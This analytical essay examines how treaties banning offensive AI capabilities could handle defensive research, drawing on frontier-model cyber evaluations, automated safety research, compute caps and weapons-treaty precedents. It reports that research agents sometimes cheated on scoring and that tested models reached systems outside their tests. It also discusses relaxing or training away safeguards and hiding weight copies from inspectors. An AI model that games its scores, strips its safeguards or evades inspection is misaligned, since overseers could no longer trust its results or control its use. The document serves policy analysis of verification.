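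A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, built around industrial control systems, where the earlier version had failed. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that 6 successes on the first network is better than the earlier version's 3, but the success on the second network suggests a real improvement. AISI notes that such gains do not always require a new model. A state that kept a model for defensive testing might therefore be able to strengthen it without training another from scratch.

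The simulations were easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the networks, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave them network access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may have understated the danger, however, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and results were still improving when the models reached that limit.

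AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimate is rough, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. If it is roughly right, a stored model would quickly fall behind newer ones in a world without a ban. The same model could remain among the strongest available for years if other countries observed the ban.

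### Access with fewer safeguards

The capability may exist before a model is released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the company's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a single file let Astra run commands on the computer. It also found a way to take full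 control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

These are OpenAI's own results, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to describe its model as powerful. But the rating also required the company to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do so. The targets were well protected, so the results fill part of the gap in AISI's tests, although breaking into one browser is still much less than carrying out a campaign against an alert organisation.

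OpenAI planned to give most users a version of Astra that refuses dangerous requests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. Defenders who search for flaws all day would trigger these safeguards constantly. OpenAI therefore offered advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's published cyber results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access.

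Anthropic had also reserved a strong model for defenders. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview had two versions, and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, received the much stronger one.

The safeguards are extra training, filters and monitoring that the owner adds to a capable model and can relax for people it trusts. A government with the same control over a model could turn it to offensive use by changing who may use it and for what, without a research programme. By contrast, the Swedish military expected in 1965 that a first bomb would take five and a half years from the decision to build it.

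Red-teaming did not create this capability, however. In its August tests, OpenAI found large gains in Astra's general programming ability as well as in cyber security, and a model that is very good at understanding and repairing software will probably be good at breaking it. If a state stopped all its red-teaming but kept its best programming models, it would keep much of the offensive capability and know less about it. States that ban offensive cyber systems would therefore have to restrict models that companies build for ordinary programming, or accept that the models' owners could misuse them.

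Under such a ban, defensive work would give a state a reason to keep the weights and run them with fewer safeguards. It would also keep staff practised at getting the most out of a model. The simulated networks might help train an attacker, since they show how far each attempt got. In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the tests, so keeping a model in a laboratory does not fully contain it.

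An attacking state would still need a way into the target, knowledge of which systems are worth attacking, and experience against defenders who respond. A state with a capable intelligence service probably has these already. Individual flaws lose their value as software makers repair them. OpenAI was telling the software's maintainers about two that Astra had found, but the model can look for new ones.

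### AI systems that do safety research

Much safety research consists of finding a bad behaviour in a model and training it out. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could do this work. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery (sycophancy), invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model.

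Each AI researcher read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model then checked the code. If it approved the code, the AI researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. All five AI researchers could see each other's results and build on them. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

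The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on just one test scored zero. The AI researchers reduced all ten faults. The leading method beat the untrained model every time on an extra test that the AI researchers had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear, and in comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only about a quarter of the gap.

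Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each of them up to eight hours. On the seven faults they worked on, the AI system overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the AI system, because it could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, because an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run and the people earned $150 an hour.

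An earlier experiment gives a reason for caution about larger models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training on correct answers, the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, while two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

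Results on a large model had improved by August. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data, and it tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. After training with the best approach, which used roughly 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was working on, so the two models may differ more in other ways.

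### The same method aimed at capability

This method does not depend on the goal being safety. An AI researcher proposes a change, trains a model, reads the score and tries again, so someone could replace the safety tests with tests of mathematics or programming. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) did almost exactly this by giving AI agents a small untrained model, one chip and ten hours, and asking them to raise the model's score on a single test of ability, such as mathematics, programming or science.

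The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2 per cent. The untrained models scored 7.5 per cent, and the versions their developers had trained for public use scored 51.1 per cent. The improvement was less impressive than it looks, because an untrained model scored 18.1 per cent after seeing a few worked examples. The agents did much better on narrow tasks. One trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software functions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

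Later agents came much closer to the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent on the same benchmark. The developer's version scored 44.8 per cent, so the agent closed about 79 per cent of the gap. The best agent in March closed 36 per cent, though that figure is an average over four models. The newer agent again beat the developer on software functions, by 93.5 to 84, but scored only 13.6 on creative writing, against the developer's 49.2.

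So a system that automates this kind of safety research can also do at least some capability research. The two sets of results do not show which it does better, because Chen and colleagues compared their agents with untrained models and first ideas, while Rank and colleagues compared theirs with the finished work of professional teams. But Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because good feedback on capability is easier to get. Some safety failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, whereas a program can mark a mathematics answer immediately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also predicts that automation will speed up both kinds of research, though possibly not equally.

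The agents in these experiments were general models that companies sell for programming and office work, with instructions and tools added. Safety researchers might reply that they could build a system that works only on safety. A developer could train a model to refuse capability research, but many requests for it would look the same as requests for safety research. Reducing invented facts, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful.

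Some plans for automated safety research also depend on capability research continuing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents works out how to make the next, more capable generation safe, while people hand over more and more of the work. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a small step of this kind, since Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability. A strict ban on AI that automates AI research might make that experiment illegal. If the ban made an exception for safety, a state could use it to keep almost the whole system running.

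A state doing defensive AI research would keep the weights of the agents, the software that lets them share results, and the people who design the tests. Although the agents are cheap, the test designers still matter, because agents trying to raise a score sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The state could fairly easily have its test designers write tests of capability instead.

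It would lack experience of research at full scale. These experiments all adjusted models that someone else had already trained from scratch. Designing and training a new frontier model takes far larger experiments, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress even when AI does the research. A state with AI research agents and plenty of chips would be close to the banned capability. If it had only the agents, it could improve existing models, which may be enough to worry other countries.

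### A worked example of a compute cap

Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) before a cap came into force. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, but a large training run might get only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones from each chip. At that rate, 200,000 chips would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in about 72 days. With 40,000 chips, it would take about a year.

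Under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same 200,000 chips would reach the limit in three and a half hours. To match the old model legally, a developer would have to reach the same capability with one five-hundredth of the compute. Better training methods and data make this easier every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer could legally match the old model after log 500 / log *g* years. That is about 5.7 years if *g* is 3 and about 3.5 years if *g* is 6.

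Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a factor of about 3 per year, which he takes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about 3, but it measures the falling price of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds somewhat faster progress than earlier work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests a factor of several per year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

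The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level another model has already reached. A developer under a cap would be trying to do the same, so the estimate is relevant even if it proves too high. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

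The wait also depends on the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. Their strictest limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The paper's table also includes the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Limit on training | Reduction needed | Wait at 3 times a year | Wait at 6 times a year | Wait at 60 times a year |
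|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 50,000-fold | 9.8 years | 6 years | 2.6 years |

The two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ would not ban the example model, though both would require a licence or monitoring. Under the others, states would have to repeatedly lower the limit to keep the capability out of reach. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that they could not do this indefinitely, because a dangerous model might eventually need so little compute that someone could train it on a single consumer chip.

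### Why a cap might slow the gains

These estimates of the wait assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace under a cap. It might not, because much of the past improvement came as developers used more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvements it tested each saved less than half the compute, and these smaller improvements together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

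Two changes explained most of the rest. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. The other was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Together they made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Both helped more at larger scales. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

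If most progress works this way, a developer barred from exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would lose the part of that progress that comes from scale, and would also find it harder to recognise good ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a method might double efficiency in a tiny model and multiply it by 1,000 in a huge one, and that nobody could know this without testing the method at several sizes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

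Barnett's evidence suggests otherwise. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half would have been possible even if researchers had never had more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

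The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Barnett puts the experiments behind the original transformer at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 25,000 times below the proposed cap. Researchers could have invented the transformer under the treaty without permission, but they could not have seen its full advantage without building much larger models. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, however much it saved, and leaves out failed experiments. He expects caps to matter more in future, because the compute behind new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

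A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency gains without stopping them. If it cut the rate from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the wait in the example would grow from 5.7 years to about 15. Some of the remaining progress could come from safety research. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most past efficiency gains, and Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was practice in choosing good training data.

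### Weights kept from before the cap

All these delays apply to a state that has to train the capability again. A state that still has the original model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Defensive research gives that state a good reason to keep the weights, since red-teaming the model requires them. FOA did not have enough plutonium for a bomb, so it had no finished weapon to keep.

The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to limit what owners can do with such models by forbidding further training above 10²³ FLOP. At the rate in the example, that is about 7,000 times the compute used in one of the ten-hour runs that Rank and colleagues gave their agents, which would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The agents were training small models, and the same work on a frontier model would take much more compute. But Sonnet 5 changed Opus 4.8's behaviour considerably with only 2,400 examples, and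 undoing safety training might take no more than that.

Safety research would be a weak justification for keeping 200,000 chips, since each training run in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues used one chip for half an hour. A state that wanted to keep that many would have to cite its commercial AI services instead. Defensive work under a compute cap would thus preserve the old weights and a staff who know how to test and adjust them. The state would still lack recent practice in running very large training jobs and a stronger successor to the model it had kept.

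## How agreements set limits on defensive research

A treaty banning an AI capability would have to settle what defenders could still do with it, such as whether a laboratory could keep a powerful old model for testing. Governments have already faced this problem with biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, because protection against them usually requires some work on the weapon itself. Some of their rules allow the work if its purpose is defence, as Sweden's 1958 mandate did. Others set a fixed limit on how much of the dangerous material a state may use, even for defence. The American inspectors who came to Ursvik checked quantities.

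### Protective purposes in biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." Prophylactic means disease-preventing, so a state may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, but the convention sets no numerical limit on how much. The ban also does not mention research, so a state can argue that its laboratory work is not yet development.

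In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and that this invited abuse and hid it. Tom Dashiell, who ran the US Defense Department's growing biodefence programme, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult to find. In 1959 a Swedish committee had reached much the same conclusion about nuclear research.

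The argument became more concrete on 4 September 2001, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret American projects in the *New York Times*. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had a small germ factory built from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do this unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified strain of anthrax to test the American vaccine. According to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, the reporters' article and their book, published soon afterwards, are the only public sources on the projects, but the site gives no reference for this.

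Officials told the reporters that the work was fully consistent with the convention and that the country needed it to counter a growing threat. Government lawyers had judged Clear Vision defensive, and the CIA argued that its copies lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb. According to MDWiki, Pentagon lawyers also approved Jefferson.

Critics cited another clause of the convention, one that bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes. That clause has no exception for protective work, so on their reading a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. The government could answer that a copy made for testing has no hostile purpose, so the argument again depends on intent. The United States had also left the project out of its annual declaration to other members, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Clear Vision*. In 2003 three American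 specialists, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, warned that other countries could interpret such work as weapons development. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention.

In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Christian Enemark accepts that most biodefence, including detectors, air filters, decontamination and training for emergency crews, is clearly harmless. He is much less convinced that "threat assessment," in which defenders study what an attacker might do, is defensive. He describes a wide grey area between what the convention allows and what it forbids.

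FOA's work falls into the same categories. Its fallout measurements resemble detectors and filters. Its miniature neutron source resembles the CIA's bomblet, since both were weapon parts that defenders could say they needed in order to understand an enemy. Its studies of a plutonium factory resemble Bacchus, except that the Americans wanted to know what terrorists could build and FOA wanted to know what Sweden could build. A rule allowing research only for protective purposes could therefore have stopped the factory studies, but only if someone outside the government had seen them.

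Probably nobody would have under the convention. In a special report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, Paxton and Yassif argue that it is very hard to know what states are doing and why, because the convention lacks monitoring and enforcement and modern biology has many uses. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Officials told the *New York Times* reporters that a significant reason was that they wanted to keep projects like these secret. That makes the government's legal defence less reassuring, because it was asking other countries to trust its motives while refusing them a way to check.

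Some countries review their own defensive research. In Australia's defence science organisation, a committee from several agencies examines biodefence projects before and during the work and can send doubtful ones to a formal review. FOA's plutonium studies could have benefited from similar oversight. But a domestic committee answers to the same government that might want to keep a weapons option, so it can more easily stop a laboratory from exceeding its orders than stop a ministry from giving improper orders.

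### What counts as manufacture

Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture." On a narrow reading, a state violates the ban only when it starts to build a device, so it may do unlimited design calculations. A broad reading also counts design work as manufacture if its purpose is to get a bomb. During the negotiations, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that a ban on the final act of manufacture would apply late in a long chain of decisions.

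In July 1968, a month before Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee how the United States interpreted the treaty's ban on manufacture. He said that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype or making components that had no use except in a nuclear explosive would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium or storing plutonium for a peaceful programme would not, nor would research on plutonium metal in developing power reactors, provided these activities were under inspection.

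Foster's test makes FOA's last plutonium experiments harder to defend, because a reactor designer has little need to know how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. Foster did not mention protective research, so whether the experiments pass his test would depend on who ordered them and why, which remains unknown. He also spoke for only one government, and the treaty's members have never agreed on a definition.

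The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with the problem by listing specific activities. Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, and not to develop neutron sources driven by explosives. It could work on certain detonation systems only for non-nuclear purposes, with the other parties' approval and under monitoring. Such a list is clearer than either reading of "manufacture," because an inspector who finds a banned simulation does not have to prove what it was for. The negotiators could write one because weapon designers had understood for decades which steps lead to a bomb, whereas drafters of an AI treaty would have to keep revising their list.

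### A tonne per state

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets numerical limits. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list that includes nerve agents such as sarin. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it, a state may have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year.

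Most production must take place at a single small plant. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The state may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare their production, but those doing protective work must.

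The state must describe a new small-scale plant, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before it opens. Every year it declares what the plant made, used and stored, and what it expects to make the next year. Inspectors visit and may install measuring instruments. At the 10-kilogram site they also check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose."

So the convention limits purpose too. A state with less than a tonne must still be able to justify the types and amounts it holds. But an inspector can measure the quantity before anyone argues about motives, and a state that exceeds the limit is in breach whatever it wanted the chemicals for.

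A similar cap on plutonium would have suited Sweden quite well. Under a one-kilogram limit, FOA could have kept its roughly 600 grams and done all its experiments, and inspectors could have confirmed that it had far too little for a bomb. The limit would have had to cover the whole country, including AE, which the government's 1960 directive did not bind. The chemical convention does this by applying its limit to a state's total holdings.

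A cap on material would not have restricted Sweden's factory studies, reactor calculations or neutron source. The Chemical Weapons Convention also doesn't restrict expertise, since a state's chemists may practise making small amounts of nerve agent for decades. It therefore permits considerable latent capability but limits the amount of weapon material ready to use. This works when making a large stock takes time and is hard to hide. It would work less well for model weights, which are easy to copy.

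### Rules proposed for AI

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies first on quantitative limits. Besides limiting training, it would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a declared facility. States would send an updated register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving them. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

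Safety work would not be exempt automatically. The international technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. It could also allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so a safety researcher who wanted to train a large, deliberately flawed model would need the consent of both. In Sweden, a doubtful case would have gone only to the researcher's own government.

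The draft would also restrict research, mainly according to its expected effect. It covers training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to build it. The list of restricted research has no separate exception for safety, so a method that made models safer and also greatly reduced the computing power needed to train them could be restricted, even if its inventor cared only about safety. Officials would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or "controlled," meaning it could continue under monitoring. Judging research by its expected effect avoids the need to prove anyone's motive, which the 1958 bill required, but someone would have to predict what the research would lead to.

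National laboratories might face lighter inspection. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. A government would probably use those sites to house a model for defending its networks. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal rules might make the agreement look unfair. The larger risk is that states would move their most questionable work to the sites with the weakest inspection.

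A state that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the inspection would first need unanimous approval from the agreement's Executive Council, whose founding members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratory. Both countries would still have their intelligence services, protected whistleblowers, and the right to place auditors in organisations that once did AI research.

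*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how to check compliance with such rules and leaves governments to decide what to forbid. It describes six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, another might still reveal a violation. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use, tap its network, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. But much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. The proposals also concern projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so a small defensive laboratory could fall outside them.

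People inside a laboratory can learn things that instruments on its chips cannot detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

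Anthropic began the arrangement in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received office space, company computers and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access for other evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR does not need approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

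The METR team normally cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears that evaluators, who may also work for its competitors, could leak the architecture, though it may share details when there is a strong enough reason. This is a fair commercial concern, but withholding the architecture would leave a serious gap under the draft treaty, whose inspectors would have to check that developers were not using new architectures.

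The team's small size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He supports the scheme but regards it as a pilot. Six people could still have learned more about FOA's purposes than the American inspectors did, if they had been able to read its letters to AE.

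The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions make sense in a product law that was not meant to stop states from hedging. But if a ministry took over a research model and used it only for attacks, the model would move from the research exclusion to the military one without ever coming under the Act.

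| Rule or proposal | Is defensive research exempt? | Is it capped? | Is it inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, if the purpose is protective | No fixed figure | No |
| NPT | Not mentioned | No | Nuclear material only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No, but allowed within limits | Yes, one tonne per state | Yes |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Only by special permission | Yes, by training compute | Yes, with less access at sensitive sites |
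| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Yes, for large projects |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Yes, where a company agrees |
| EU AI Act | Mostly | No | No, where the exclusions apply |

### Inspecting a defensive laboratory

Suppose a state has joined a treaty that bans offensive cyber systems and sets the draft's limits on training. The state's one defensive laboratory has 60 staff, 2,000 H100 chips and a model from before the treaty that can break into poorly defended networks. The laboratory uses the model to look for flaws in software that hospitals and power companies depend on, and to attack simulated networks. The treaty allows this work but forbids the state to prepare attacks on anyone else.

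An inspector would probably start with the chips, because they are the easiest part to count. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 2,000 together would reach the draft's limit for further training of an old model, 10²³ FLOP, in about 35 hours. An annual visit, or even the 90-day register, would be too slow to catch this. The inspector would need instruments that run continuously, and slow connections between the chips would help.

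The inspector could also ask, as under the chemical convention, whether the laboratory needs so many chips. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, ten simulated attacks of 100 million tokens each would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Even at a quarter of their training speed, the 2,000 chips could perform that many operations in 17 minutes. Running one such series of tests a day would take little more than 1 per cent of the laboratory's chips.

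The director could reply that the rest were searching millions of lines of hospital software for flaws. This might well be true, and it is hard to say how much searching is enough. Inspectors can therefore enforce a limit based on need only as well as they understand the work, so the treaty would also need a fixed cap.

To keep track of the weights, an inspector would need a list of every model and every authorised copy. The laboratory could let the inspector's own software compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them, without handing the weights over. A different fingerprint on the next visit would show that someone had changed the model, for example by training it further. The fingerprint could not reveal a secret copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive,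 so inspectors would also have to monitor the network and check what people carry out of the building.

The most useful records for an inspector would be the orders for work, just as FOA's 1961 request for a plutonium study was the most useful record for historians. The inspector should be able to see which ministries and agencies commission the laboratory's work, what they ask for and who receives the results. Activity logs would show whether the model had attacked only approved targets. The inspector would also need the programs that score the laboratory's automated research, to check that they still test for safety.

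Staff roles matter because the same person can do both kinds of work. Inspectors would want to know who can run the model with its safeguards relaxed, who designs the tests, and who spends part of the week at an intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors interview researchers and track their job changes. Interviews would reveal less if the employer divided up the work, as the Swedes did.

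The laboratory could fairly keep some of this secret. It would have the strongest case for withholding unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use a list of weak points in the country's hospitals, and the inspectors might come from a rival state. It could also withhold patients' data and the sources of intelligence about foreign hackers. It would have a much weaker case for hiding how many chips it had, how much computing they had done, the fingerprints of its models or which agencies gave it orders.

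Delayed inspection could settle part of the dispute over flaws. The laboratory could seal a dated list of every flaw it found and open it after, say, six months to inspectors, who would check how many it had reported to the software's makers. Defenders normally want flaws repaired and attackers don't, so a long list of unreported flaws in foreign software would be good evidence that the laboratory's purpose had changed. But the laboratory could keep its most valuable discoveries off the list, and some flaws take longer than six months to repair.

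Large changes would be fairly easy to notice. A new training run, a delivery of chips or a second data centre would leave traces in electricity use, purchases or satellite pictures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking what people do with an existing model is much harder than finding out whether they are training a new one.

Some of the changes that matter most for a cyber ban are small. The director could give ten military officers access to the model, and the chips would run as before. An operator could develop an attack using a simulated copy of a foreign power station, and this might look exactly like testing a domestic one. Someone could train away the model's remaining safeguards while staying well below the draft's limits. With a copy of the weights, they could do this elsewhere on up to 16 chips, which the owner would not have to declare.
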